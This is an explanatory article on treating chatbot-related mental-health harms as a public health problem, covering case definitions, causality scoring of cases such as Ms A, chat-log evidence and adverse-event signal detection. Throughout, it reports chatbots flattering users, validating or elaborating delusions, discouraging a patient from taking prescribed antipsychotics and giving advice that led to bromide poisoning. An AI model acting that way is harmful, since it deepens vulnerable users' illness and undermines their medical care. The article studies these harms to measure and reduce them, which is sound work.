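# Public health surveillance and epidemiology for chatbot harms

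## Why public health methods are proposed for chatbots

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. Widely used chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on large language models (LLMs), which learn from enormous quantities of text to produce plausible replies. Most people use them to look things up or get work done. Some people also confide in them, and a number of those people have killed themselves, become delusional or withdrawn from their friends. Whether the chatbot contributed to these harms is usually disputed.

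Some clinicians, researchers and lawyers propose treating chatbot harms as a public health problem. This would mean collecting reports, counting cases, estimating rates, looking for causes and then acting, as health agencies do for drug side effects, disease outbreaks and gambling.

### The alleged harms

Suicide is the most serious of these harms. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by the Virginia legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), reports that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, faced five wrongful-death suits as of November 2025. In March 2026 *Time* reported on a suit alleging that Google's Gemini drove a man to suicide. A complaint gives one side's account, before any court has weighed the evidence.

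Other users have developed delusions, or had existing ones worsen, during long exchanges with a chatbot. The press calls this "AI psychosis". "AI-associated psychosis" is more careful because it covers psychotic symptoms that begin or worsen alongside chatbot use without assuming the cause. Neither term is an established diagnosis. Many writers suspect that sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user, contributes. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 accounts of mental harm, 95 from users themselves and 90 from relatives, partners or friends. Raters found descriptions consistent with delusional beliefs in 102 accounts, and in 50 of those the chatbot had reportedly validated the belief. The accounts help show what such cases look like, but they can't be used to estimate how common the cases are because all 185 people volunteered their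 stories.

Dependence and social withdrawal are reported mostly with companion chatbots, which people use as friends or romantic partners. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) describes interviews with 58 users of the companion chatbot Soulmate after it shut down. The users compared the loss to a death, and some tried to rebuild the companion on another service. Teenagers on a forum about Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, wrote about losing sleep, doing worse in school and relapsing.

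Chatbots can also harm people by giving bad advice. A 60-year-old man who wanted to cut chloride out of his diet consulted ChatGPT, replaced his table salt with sodium bromide and ended up in hospital with paranoia and hallucinations from bromide poisoning. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026) retell the case in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* and stress that his doctors could never retrieve the conversation.

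### How many people use chatbots, and for what

OpenAI alone has 1.2 billion weekly users, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, found that about half use chatbots, about a quarter use them daily, and one in ten use them for emotional support. Among adults under 30, 20% turn to chatbots for emotional support or advice, compared with 2% of those aged 65 and over (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026). *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025) found in early 2025 that 13.1% of Americans aged 12 to 21, some 5.4 million people, had sought advice from AI when sad, angry or nervous. Of those, 92.7% called the advice somewhat or very helpful.

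Other surveys give different numbers. Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, found that 65% of US adults had used a language model in the past week. That is higher than Pew's figure for the share who use chatbots at all, though a past-week figure should be lower. The survey took place in May, three months after Pew's, but that can hardly explain the whole gap, so differences in wording and samples probably explain part of it. The spread is wider still for emotional use. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, puts the share of adult internet users with significant emotional or social interactions with AI at 27%, nearly three times Pew's one in ten, but its list of qualifying uses includes amusing oneself. Estimates of how many people are at risk can therefore differ by a factor of two or three depending on which survey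 they use.

### From counting cases to finding causes

Public health surveillance is the continuous collection and analysis of health data to decide when and how to act. Epidemiology is the study of how often health problems occur in a population, who has them, and why. Work on a new hazard tends to follow a sequence of steps, though the steps overlap.

Public health surveillance begins with a case definition, the fixed criteria for deciding which events to count. Suppose a man who has had schizophrenia for ten years comes to believe that ChatGPT is sending him coded messages. Two investigators without a shared definition may well disagree on whether he is a case, and their totals will then differ for reasons unrelated to chatbots. The unit being counted also matters. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) gives an example of a precise monitoring question,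 which counts only conversations in which a US user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encourages or fails to discourage such thoughts or behavior.

Drug regulators collect reports of adverse events, meaning any harmful occurrence that follows or accompanies use of a product, whether or not the product caused it. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance* distinguishes these from adverse drug reactions, for which there are at least reasonable grounds to suspect the drug. A suicide two days after a long night of chatting with a chatbot is an adverse event even if the conversation made no difference. The term is deliberately broad, which is useful because the family member or doctor who files a report can seldom judge the cause. If thirty reports in one month describe users who stopped sleeping and announced a great scientific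 discovery, all after the same software update, investigators have a signal, meaning a pattern that suggests a causal link and warrants investigation without proving one.

Turning a count of reports into a rate requires a denominator, the number of people, conversations or hours at risk. If an event happens to one person in 100,000 each year for reasons unrelated to chatbots, it will happen about 12,000 times a year among 1.2 billion users, and some of those people will have been using a chatbot shortly beforehand.

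The two main rates in epidemiology are prevalence, the share of people who have a condition at a point in time or over a period, and incidence, the number of new cases that arise in a period. If 50 of a companion chatbot's 1,000 users meet the criteria for dependence on 1 January, the prevalence is 5%. If 19 of the other 950 become dependent during the year, the incidence is 19 in 950, or 2% a year. A health service needs the prevalence to plan treatment, while an investigator needs the incidence to find out whether last month's update made the problem worse.

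The search for causes starts from exposure, which means contact with the suspected cause. For a drug, this is a dose of a known substance, but for a chatbot it could be any use at all, hours per day, or a particular behaviour such as flattery. Even if people who are more exposed turn out to be in worse health, the exposure may not be the cause. Confounding occurs when a third factor drives both, as when a person who loses a job has more time for chatbots and also more cause for despair. Reverse causation occurs when the outcome leads to the exposure, as when people turn to chatbots because they are depressed. A review by Diel and colleagues cites a study by Huang and colleagues that surveyed 3,843 adolescents at two points in time. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. This result shows how badly a survey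 taken only once can mislead, though it comes from one study of one age group. The review also cites a meta-analysis of 21 papers on loneliness, which found positive associations in both directions.

Once investigators have a plausible cause and someone intervenes, the next step is to check whether the intervention worked. For example, if a company ended late-night sessions for minors, the incidence of crises among those users would have to fall more than it did among similar users whose sessions the company did not change.

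### Thalidomide and the case for listening to anecdotes

The best-known precedent is thalidomide, a sedative that doctors in many countries gave to pregnant women for nausea around 1960. Some of the women gave birth to children with missing or severely shortened limbs. No agency was watching for such a pattern, so it was left to individual doctors to notice it among their own patients and warn others. Epidemiological studies later confirmed the link. Governments then set up permanent systems to collect reports of suspected side effects, such as Britain's Yellow Card scheme. Modern pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of drugs after approval, began with these systems.

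In Open Forum's *AI chatbots and mental health*, the psychiatrist Alexandre Hudon writes that early warnings in medicine often come from case reports, lawsuits and public debate before anyone studies the problem systematically, and that AI may be on the same path. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) goes further and suggests that regulators adapt the Yellow Card scheme to record mental health harms from AI.

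Thalidomide shows that scattered anecdotes can be right and that waiting for proof can cause harm. But it was an unusually easy case. The limb defects were otherwise so rare that a few in one clinic stood out, and doctors could ask whether the mothers had taken a particular drug. Suicide, depression and psychosis were common long before chatbots and have many causes, so a few cases among chatbot users are much weaker evidence that chatbots caused them. The choice of precedent also reflects a selection effect, since clusters of anecdotes that turned out to be false alarms do not become famous.

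Hudon recognizes that the anecdotes are weak evidence. Hudon and colleagues examined 71 news articles on 36 cases of mental health crisis involving chatbots. Suicides made up more than half of the cases whose severity was clearly described, which reflects what newspapers print. Many articles described the chatbot as contributing to the crisis or causing it, but they mentioned earlier mental illness, drug use or other strains inconsistently. Formal clinical or police records were cited for only one case. Hudon concludes that there is no reliable estimate of how often such harms occur or whether they are increasing.

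### What researchers have studied so far

A scoping review maps the existing research on a topic without pooling the results. For theirs, Diel and colleagues searched five databases and other sources, identified 3,137 articles and kept 119 on harms of LLM chatbots to mental health. They sorted these by topic. Some articles count under more than one design.

| Topic | Articles | Main designs |
|---|---|---|
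| Risks in general | 32 | All conceptual |
| Use for mental health support | 29 | 18 tests with invented user messages, 5 interview studies |
| Overreliance in thinking and study | 15 | 5 correlational, 4 interview studies, 3 experiments |
| Dependence | 36 | 19 cross-sectional, 6 interview studies, 4 forum analyses |
| AI-associated psychosis | 7 | 6 conceptual, 1 test with invented user messages |

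About 40 of the articles are conceptual, reasoning from theory or from cases already in circulation. Another 20 sent invented messages to chatbots and graded the replies. Dependence has the most research on actual users, but the typical study is cross-sectional. It measures chatbot use and mood in the same people at the same moment, so it cannot rule out confounding or reverse causation. Only one of the 36 articles on dependence is a longitudinal study. The evidence is strongest for overreliance, where experiments suggest that people perform worse after handing mental work to a chatbot, though this finding is more about learning than illness. Diel and colleagues found essentially no research on whether a harmful reply makes a user's mental health worse, which is the question the lawsuits raise.

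The review excluded studies of benefits by design, so it cannot show whether chatbots do more good than harm. It included preprints and did not grade the quality of the studies. It reports finding no randomised controlled trials, yet it summarises one with 981 participants. Its search ended in November 2025, before the 185 volunteered accounts appeared. Those accounts add evidence from real people on psychosis, a topic for which the review found six conceptual papers and a simulation. They are still case reports, the kind of evidence that first raised concern about thalidomide.

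### Testing a model and watching its users

AI developers and academics already look for dangerous behaviour by testing models, often before release. In one test, which Diel and colleagues describe, Yeung and colleagues simulated users whose messages grew steadily more delusional and scored the replies of several chatbots. The chatbots reinforced delusions to differing degrees, and did worse when the user hinted at the delusion than when the user stated it outright. The advantages of such tests are that nobody gets hurt, every model receives the same messages, and anyone can repeat the test on the next version.

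A tester, though, observes only the model's output. The test does not show whether a real person would have written those messages, believed the reply or become more ill because of it. Diel and colleagues add that testers typically open a fresh chat, whereas real users bring a long history and a personalised account, and replies get worse as a chat goes on. DeVerna and colleagues note more generally that benchmarks measure a system before anyone uses it. To catch the bromide poisoning in advance, for example, a tester would have had to think of asking how to replace chloride in the diet.

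Surveillance starts with what happens to people, so it can pick up harms that no tester imagined. But it can detect a harm only after someone has been hurt, and only if the harm leaves a trace. As DeVerna and colleagues point out, a doctor's advice is recorded in a chart and a harmful drug leads to an adverse-event report, while a chat is normally visible only to the user and the company. A user whom a chatbot wrongly reassures about a symptom may never connect the late diagnosis with the conversation, in which case the chatbot's role would go unreported.

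*An Echo Chamber of One* therefore calls for monitoring after release as well as testing before it, and *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models* likewise treats the two as complements. The latter adds that methods from drug and device safety need adapting to systems whose answers vary, depend on the dialogue and change with continual updates. A thalidomide tablet contained the same substance in 1961 as in 1959, but "ChatGPT" is the name of a succession of models, so a rate estimated in spring may describe a product that has disappeared by winter. The question of which public health tools can be used for such a product, and with what changes, arises at the first step, which is deciding what to count.

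## Deciding what counts as a chatbot-related harm

A count of chatbot harms depends on how strictly the investigator defines a case. A broad definition is sensitive: it includes nearly all the true cases, but also people whose illness has nothing to do with a chatbot. A narrow definition is more specific, so it excludes those people but misses some true cases. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) could have reported 3, 28 or 56 patients from the records of one American medical centre. The count would have been 3 if it included only people in whom a chatbot seemed to have set off the first symptoms, 28 if it included everyone whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use, and 56 if it also included people with delusions about AI but no documented use of a chatbot.

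The better definition depends on the purpose. An agency that wants early warning should start with a broad definition, because it can discard a false alarm later but can't investigate a case it never recorded. Including cases the chatbot didn't cause is a bigger problem when comparing products. Suppose two chatbots have a million users each. One causes 20 psychotic episodes a year and the other causes 10, and each also has 100 users a year who have psychotic episodes for unrelated reasons. A definition that includes all these episodes gives totals of 120 and 110, so a twofold difference in risk looks like a difference of 9%.

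Much of the confusion over "AI psychosis" comes from people using different definitions without stating them. John Torous, a Boston psychiatrist who specialises in psychosis, expected a wave of patients when he read the news stories, but it never came. In Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026), he complains that any case involving AI now gets the label. The unit being counted can also be unclear. Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin (2026) describe their review, *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, as an analysis of 35 cases, but the 35 are publications. "Case 8" is a survey of 1,004 Chinese students, "Case 9" is a theoretical article, and "Case 13" is a review of 36 cases from the news.

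### Is AI-associated psychosis a distinct disorder?

Most accounts of AI-associated psychosis describe roughly the same mechanism. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) describes a person who starts using a chatbot for work or study, finds it helpful and moves on to personal or philosophical subjects. Loneliness, stress or sleeplessness prolongs the conversations. The chatbot affirms the user's ideas and sometimes invents facts to support them. The user grows more certain and confides more in the chatbot, with no friend or doctor to object. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) adds that chatbots copy a user's wording and draw on the user's personal history, so their replies develop a belief as well as endorse it.

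Augustin and colleagues cite an analysis by Moore and colleagues of chat logs from 19 users. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and more than 45% of all messages contained delusional content. All 19 users had already been through a delusional spiral, so these figures can't show whether sycophancy started the spirals. Olisaeloka and colleagues consider it equally plausible that an existing vulnerability leads people to use chatbots intensively, and the heavy use then makes them worse. Augustin and colleagues write that no reported case has established causation.

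Psychiatrists disagree on whether the pattern deserves its own diagnosis, and *An Echo Chamber of One* sets out both sides. A recognised diagnosis would prompt doctors to ask about chatbots, much as the World Health Organization's recognition of gaming disorder in 2018 drew attention to problem gaming, and shared criteria would make studies comparable. The reported cases also seem somewhat different from familiar psychotic illness. Delusions are the main symptom, hallucinations are rare, and people withdraw from friends while becoming intensely sociable with the chatbot. Some chatbot users gladly let the chatbot make their decisions, whereas some patients with schizophrenia feel that an outside force controls them against their will.

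On the other side, doctors already record triggers such as bereavement without inventing a disease for each one, and existing diagnoses cover short, sudden psychotic episodes. Using the popular term also means assuming a cause, and people already apply it to mania without psychosis and to emotional dependence. A well-publicised label may even change what it describes, if people start to interpret their experiences through a term they saw online or in a chatbot's reply.

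The case for waiting to define a new disorder looks stronger for now, because the supposedly distinctive features come from news stories and single case reports, and nobody knows whether a representative group of patients would show them. Surveillance can start without a new disorder as long as there is a shared case definition. Road-safety agencies, for example, count deaths in crashes involving alcohol without treating them as a special kind of death. *An Echo Chamber of One* recommends agreeing on that definition through a formal consensus process that includes psychiatrists, AI researchers and people who have had the experience.

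*Digital Adverse Events* proposes a broader label that avoids the dispute. It defines a digital adverse event as an unintended negative outcome, whether cognitive, emotional, behavioural, relational or psychiatric, that is associated in time with the use of a digital system. Events are classified by symptom type, presumed mechanism, severity, user vulnerability and system features. The definition covers dependence and social withdrawal and assumes nothing about cause. As a case definition, however, it is extremely sensitive. Without a time limit, almost any negative experience of a daily user would qualify. Classifying events by presumed mechanism also reintroduces the causal judgement that the definition leaves out. Stanford Center for Digital Health's *AI Safety* summarises a workshop whose participants stressed the need to distinguish harmful outcomes from the mechanisms behind them. In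 practice, that means recording the outcome first and judging the mechanism later.

### Catalyst, amplifier, coauthor or object

*Beyond artificial intelligence psychosis* (Flathers, Roux and Torous, 2026) provides a typology for that later judgement, sorting cases by the chatbot's role. The typology comes from Torous's group, the Division of Digital Psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

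A chatbot is a *catalyst* if it sets off psychotic symptoms in a previously healthy person. This is the strongest causal claim of the four, because it implies that without the chatbot the episode would not have happened, or at least not then. Torous believes such cases are very rare. They are also hard to prove. A clean psychiatric history is weak evidence that the chatbot caused the episode, since everyone with schizophrenia has a first episode, often in early adulthood.

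An *amplifier* worsens symptoms that already exist. Torous imagines a patient who is managing an illness well until they lose sleep and friends because of an all-night romance with a chatbot. The chatbot may have caused the relapse or made it worse, but it did not cause the illness.

A *coauthor* chatbot helps the user develop a harmful story and encourages the user to act on it. The standard example is a teenager who broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle in 2021, intending to kill the Queen, after a companion chatbot had encouraged the plan. But according to the sentencing remarks in *R v Chail* (Judiciary of England and Wales, 2023), he was searching online for "Sandringham Christmas" in September and bought his crossbow on 9 November, before joining the app, Replika, on 2 December. The chatbot almost certainly didn't give him the idea, though it may have strengthened his resolve.

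Calling a chatbot the *object* of a delusion implies no causal role. For example, someone developing schizophrenia may decide that a chatbot has supernatural powers. Torous expects that such a person would probably develop schizophrenia even without access to the chatbot.

One patient can fit several of these roles, and choosing among them requires a judgment about cause. Investigators can assign a role only after examining the case, so they can't use it to decide whether to count the case.

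### Judging cause in a single case

Drug safety specialists have long judged whether a medicine caused a patient's reaction. They look at whether the reaction followed the drug, whether it faded when the patient stopped taking the drug (dechallenge), whether it came back when the patient resumed (rechallenge), and whether something else could explain it. *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods* describes two common ways of combining the answers. In the WHO-UMC system, a rater weighs the evidence as a whole and chooses one of six categories: certain, probable, possible, unlikely, conditional (awaiting more information) or unassessable. The Naranjo scale, published in 1981, has ten scored questions. A total of 9 or more is rated "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and anything lower "doubtful".

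*"You're Not Crazy"* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in enough detail to try this on a chatbot. Ms A, a 26-year-old medical professional, had depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder but had never been psychotic. She was taking methylphenidate, a stimulant. After 36 hours awake on call, she began using ChatGPT, partly to find out whether her brother, who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself. During another sleepless night, the chatbot warned that it could not replace him, but it also described "digital resurrection tools" and assured her that she wasn't crazy. Hours later she entered a psychiatric hospital, agitated and convinced that she could communicate with him.

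Her doctors withheld the methylphenidate and gave her antipsychotics, and the delusions cleared. After she left hospital, her psychiatrist stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the methylphenidate, and she went back to ChatGPT. Three months later, after losing sleep on a trip, she became delusional again.

The table applies the relevant questions from the *Naranjo Adverse Drug Reaction Probability Scale* to Ms A, with the chatbot in place of the drug. The lenient column shows the scores when events are taken at face value. The strict column shows the scores when a change earns no points if it coincided with another plausible cause. The other four questions, on placebo, blood concentration, dose and earlier reactions, add nothing to either total.

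| Question | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Are there earlier conclusive reports of this reaction? | No, 0 | No, 0 |
| Did it begin after the exposure? | Yes, +2 | Yes, +2 |
| Did it improve when the exposure stopped? | Yes, +1 | Unknown, 0 |
| Did it return when the exposure resumed? | Yes, +2 | Unknown, 0 |
| Could other causes explain it? | Yes, −1 | Yes, −1 |
| Is there objective evidence of the event? | Yes, +1 | Yes, +1 |
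| Total | 5, "probable" | 2, "possible" |

The strict reading is more sensible. Ms A had resumed the stimulant and lost sleep before she relapsed, so the relapse isn't clear evidence of a successful rechallenge with the chatbot. Augustin and colleagues summarise it as a relapse after she stopped antipsychotics and returned to the chatbot. Pierre and colleagues note that the second set of delusions arose largely without encouragement from ChatGPT, which by then ran on a newer model that she found harder to manipulate. Under the lenient reading, methylphenidate scores 6, one point more than the chatbot, because psychosis is an established side effect of stimulants. The scale can't separate the effects of two exposures that stop and start together.

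Drug specialists don't find these judgements easy either. In *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment*, seven investigators used a newer tool to rate 37 published case reports. Their agreement was 0.43 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A further drawback of the Naranjo scale is that its designers meant it for trials of new medicines, according to LiverTox, a US government reference on liver injury from drugs.

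### What chat logs add

For some questions, a chat log is much better evidence than a drug record. A prescription doesn't prove that the patient swallowed the tablet, whereas a complete log gives the time and content of every message. It can also show who introduced an idea. Ms A herself raised the idea that her brother had survived digitally and pressed the chatbot to "unlock" information about him. The chatbot's replies then elaborated on the idea. Pierre and colleagues conclude from the logs that the chatbot helped form the delusion and was not merely its passive object.

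*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s with no psychiatric history who took a large amount of psilocybin, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol, and then slept about five hours in six nights. The log in the paper covers his conversation with ChatGPT from soon after he took the drugs until he was in hospital. ChatGPT's replies included some sensible advice, such as to sleep and not to quit his job without a plan, but they mostly endorsed his "spiritual awakening" and played down the possibility of mania. Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the likelier cause of the episode and say that the chatbot's contribution, if any, is impossible to determine.

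There is better evidence that the chatbot affected his treatment. Its replies discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic his doctors had prescribed, and he cited its advice when he refused the drug. Abesadze and colleagues summarise a similar report by Palaniyappan and colleagues about a 19-year-old whose medication seemed not to work. He was not taking his tablets, and a chatbot he called Noah had endorsed his fear that all chemicals are poisons. He improved after his doctors switched him to a long-acting injection and helped him rebuild human contact. Refusing treatment should therefore count as a separate outcome, because the claim that a chatbot contributed to a refusal is narrower than the claim that it caused psychosis, and chat logs can come much closer to supporting it.

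Anyone with the chat log can also send the same message to another model, a test that has no equivalent for drugs. The man in Shah and Morrin's report did this after he recovered, and the other model suggested that he see a doctor. A safer reply was therefore possible, but it might not have changed what he did.

A log still can't show how the user would have fared without the chatbot. It also doesn't show what the user was thinking, what happened offline or what was said in other chats. Shah and Morrin acknowledge that their patient might have asked for supportive replies in a conversation they never saw.

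### Harm that builds over weeks

The simplest way to use chat logs is to count harmful messages. This works for acute dangers, such as a reply that encourages suicide. Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026) argue in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* that this method misses much of the harm because users often deteriorate over days or weeks. A person can lose sleep, use the chatbot compulsively and withdraw from other people without ever receiving a message that a reviewer would flag. Morrin and colleagues compare focusing on the final output to running an alcohol programme that targets only people who are already visibly jaundiced.

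Part of the argument depends on chatbots' replies getting worse over long conversations, which OpenAI has acknowledged. In its 40-turn test on suicide and self-harm, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable responses as the conversation went on, while the October version was more consistent. Many multi-turn tests stop after about five turns, but the spirals that clinicians describe often last hundreds of exchanges.

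The other part rests on individual tragedies. A 16-year-old in California died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversation with ChatGPT, including more than 3,000 messages about his mental health and suicidal thoughts. A definition based only on the worst message would date the harm to the end of that period. But once readers know how a story ended, any long log can look like a steady decline. To find out which early signs predict harm, researchers would have to compare such logs with equally long ones from people who stayed well.

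Even so, the argument implies that surveillance should count episodes in a person's life, each with a date for the first noticeable change and another for the crisis. A month of conversations would then count once, and a case could qualify even if no single reply broke a rule. Morrin and colleagues also want information about the person alongside the text, such as how they are sleeping and how certain they feel, because two people can write similar words in very different states of mind.

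### Dependence and loneliness

Dependence usually can't be dated even roughly, unlike psychosis that leads to a hospital admission, so the number of cases counted depends on the cut-off score. In Zhang and colleagues' survey of Chinese students, 8.3% reported heavy dependence, defined as a score of 8 to 10. Lowering the cut-off to 7 could raise that figure even if the students' answers stayed the same.

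Gaming disorder offers a better model for defining dependence on chatbots. Its definition requires losing control over gaming, putting it ahead of other activities and continuing despite harm, normally for at least a year. Under a similar definition, someone who talked to a companion chatbot every night but kept up a job and friendships would not count as a case. Distress at losing access would not be enough either, since the Soulmate users who mourned their companions may have been attached to them without being dependent. Because no one can name the day dependence began, investigators would have to measure the same people repeatedly and place the onset between two measurements.

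Loneliness fits a case definition even less well. It varies by degree, so a report that a user is lonely is almost useless without an earlier measurement to compare it with. Time spent with other people needs to be measured separately. *An Echo Chamber of One* notes that some users redirect their social lives towards the chatbot, and such a person might see friends less and yet feel less lonely. Loneliness is better studied as an average change in a group followed over time than as a number of cases.

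### The minimum fields of a case record

*An Echo Chamber of One* suggests that psychiatrists take a "technological history" covering a patient's use of AI, attachment to it and reaction to periods without it. These topics and the questions from drug safety make a short list of fields for a usable case record.

| Field | What to record |
|---|---|
| Outcome | The symptom or event, its severity, and who assessed it |
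| Timing | First noticeable change, crisis, and last chatbot use before each |
| Exposure | Product and model version, text or voice, hours per day, use at night |
| Content | What the chatbot's replies contained, and whether the source is a full log, excerpts or memory |
| Other causes | Psychiatric and family history, drugs, sleep, recent losses |
| Course | What happened when use stopped or resumed, and what else changed then |
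| Identity | A code that prevents double counting of a case in the news, a lawsuit and a journal |

The chatbot's role and the strength of the causal evidence should be assessed later, preferably by someone other than the person who filed the report.

Outbreak investigators often grade cases instead of choosing between a broad and a narrow definition, and the same approach would work here. A suspected case of AI-associated psychosis could be anyone who develops new or worse delusions within 30 days of using a chatbot. The case would become probable once a clinician had assessed the person and documented prolonged use before the change, and confirmed if logs also showed the chatbot affirming or elaborating the belief. The 30-day limit is arbitrary, but keeping it fixed makes counts comparable.

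"Confirmed" would mean only that a case met the full definition. Ms A would qualify, and so would the man who took psilocybin, even though his doctors mainly blame the drugs. The man with bromide poisoning would be counted under a different outcome, injury from bad advice. A relative could supply enough information for a suspected case in a few minutes, but a confirmed case would require both a clinician and the chat log.

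## Adverse-event reporting: from drugs to chatbots

Many proposals for tracking chatbot harm start from the reporting systems that governments set up after thalidomide. The main American database is the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS). It holds more than 24 million reports from 1969 to March 2022, according to De's *Reporting and Public Viewing of Individual Case Safety Reports (ICSRs)*. In March 2026 the FDA began merging FAERS with its databases for vaccines, devices, food and tobacco, which together received about 6 million reports a year. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs Britain's Yellow Card scheme.

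### What happens to a drug report

Suppose a woman starts taking a new sleeping tablet and a week later drives her car while asleep. In the United States, she, her husband or her doctor can report this to the FDA, on a form called MedWatch, or to the manufacturer, which must pass the report on to the FDA. Reporting is voluntary for all three. If the event is serious and the drug's label doesn't mention it, the manufacturer has 15 days to pass the report on. Most reports in FAERS, the FDA's adverse-event database, arrive through manufacturers.

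According to MHRA's *Pharmacovigilance*, a Yellow Card report needs only some detail about the patient, the reporter's details, the suspect drug and the suspected reaction. In *What to include in your Yellow Card of an adverse drug reaction*, the MHRA also asks for the dose, the dates, the seriousness of the reaction, any treatment, the outcome and, for vaccines, the batch number. The FDA codes each event with a standard medical vocabulary called MedDRA, so that "sleep-driving" and "drove while asleep" count as the same kind of event.

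If the husband phones the manufacturer and the doctor fills in a MedWatch form, the FDA gets two reports of the same drive. Regulators look for such duplicates by matching details such as age, sex, drug, reaction and date. According to FDA's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for the Quarterly Data Extract (QDE)* (2015), FAERS gives each case a number and stores later information as a new version of that case. De acknowledges that many duplicates remain.

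Software then checks whether the tablet and sleep-driving appear together unusually often. If they do, specialists look for evidence beyond the reports, such as trials, epidemiological studies and data from other countries. The FDA publishes a quarterly list of possible signals. According to FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks*, a drug's place on the list means only that an evaluation is under way. The FDA may conclude that the drug is not associated with the risk. Otherwise it can require a new warning, a risk-management plan or more data, or take the drug off the market. In 2019 it put its most prominent warning on zolpidem and two similar sleeping pills after finding 66 cases, over 26 years, of serious injury or death during sleepwalking, sleep-driving and similar behaviour. So few cases were enough because people rarely drive while asleep for any other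 reason.

### How the software finds a signal

The reports don't show how many people took the tablet without trouble, so the software compares reports with other reports. The measure used on Yellow Card data, according to *Privacy preserving data anonymization of spontaneous ADE reporting system dataset*, is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR):

PRR = [a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)]

Here *a* is the number of reports that link the product to the event, and *b* is the number that link the product to anything else. For all other products in the database, *c* is the number of reports of the event and *d* is the number of reports of anything else. A PRR of 1 means the event makes up the same share of reports for this product as for the rest. *Signal mining of botulinum toxin type A adverse events* uses a common rule, under which a signal requires at least three reports, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-squared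 statistic of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts depart from those expected if product and event were unrelated.

A hypothetical database contains 7,000 reports about chatbots. Chatbot A accounts for 1,000 of them, including 40 about delusions. The other chatbots account for 6,000, including 60 about delusions. Delusions therefore make up 4% of the reports about A and 1% of the reports about the others, which gives a PRR of 4. Chi-squared is about 55, so A easily passes the test.

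The table shows how much the ratio can change while the risk to users stays the same, so A's users are not necessarily four times as likely to become delusional.

| What changes | Delusion reports for A | Delusion reports for the others | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 of 1,000 | 60 of 6,000 | 4.0 |
| News coverage prompts 60 more delusion reports about A | 100 of 1,060 | 60 of 6,000 | 9.4 |
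| News coverage prompts 60 more delusion reports about the others | 40 of 1,000 | 120 of 6,060 | 2.0 |
| A billing error prompts 1,000 complaints about A | 40 of 2,000 | 60 of 6,000 | 2.0 |

Drug specialists use the term "notoriety bias" for the effect of publicity on reporting. The bias can spread to similar products. A methods guide, *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, gives the example of reports of muscle breakdown on other statins after cerivastatin left the market. *Real-world pharmacovigilance analysis of adverse events*, which examines antidepressants in young people, warns that conspicuous events such as suicidality may attract more reports than less noticeable ones. The methods guide says that, according to recent studies, notoriety bias matters less for signal detection than it once seemed to, and it suggests comparing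 reports from before and after the publicity.

For chatbot A, it would help to know when each delusion began as well as when somebody reported it. If the 60 extra delusions began at various times over the previous two years, the news story probably explains the jump in reports. If most began in the three weeks after an update, investigators should look at the update.

### What breaks when the product is a chatbot

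Analyses of FAERS compare each drug with thousands of others, whereas a chatbot database would contain a few large products and one very large one. OpenAI still had around 60% of the traffic to the main chatbots at the end of 2025, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*. A problem with the biggest product can hide the same problem in a smaller one. Suppose the biggest chatbot has 9,000 reports, a small companion app has 100, and 10% of each product's reports concern delusions. All the other chatbots together have 900 reports, of which 2% concern delusions. The companion app's percentage is five times that of these other chatbots. But the standard calculation compares the app with everything else in the database, which is mostly the biggest chatbot, and gives a ratio of about 1.1.

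If all chatbots cause delusions at the same rate, perhaps because they all flatter their users, none will stand out. A harm common to all chatbots would show up only if the database also included other products, such as social media and video games. Even then, the comparison would depend on whether people report harm from social media as readily as harm from chatbots.

Companies also change their chatbots without giving users anything like a batch number. Suppose that an earlier version of A accounted for 30 of the 40 delusion reports but only 100 of A's 1,000 reports overall. Its PRR against the other chatbots would be 30, while the PRR for A's other versions combined would be about 1.1. An analyst who knows only the product's name sees a ratio of 4 and may look for a problem in a model that the company has already replaced. Few users could name the version they were talking to, but the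 company could usually work it out from the date and time.

People harmed by a chatbot may not recognize the harm. Someone convinced they have made a great discovery has no reason to report a side effect, so relatives will often have to report it. Doctors can report a case only if they know about the patient's chatbot use, and psychiatrists do not yet routinely take the "technological history" that *An Echo Chamber of One* recommends.

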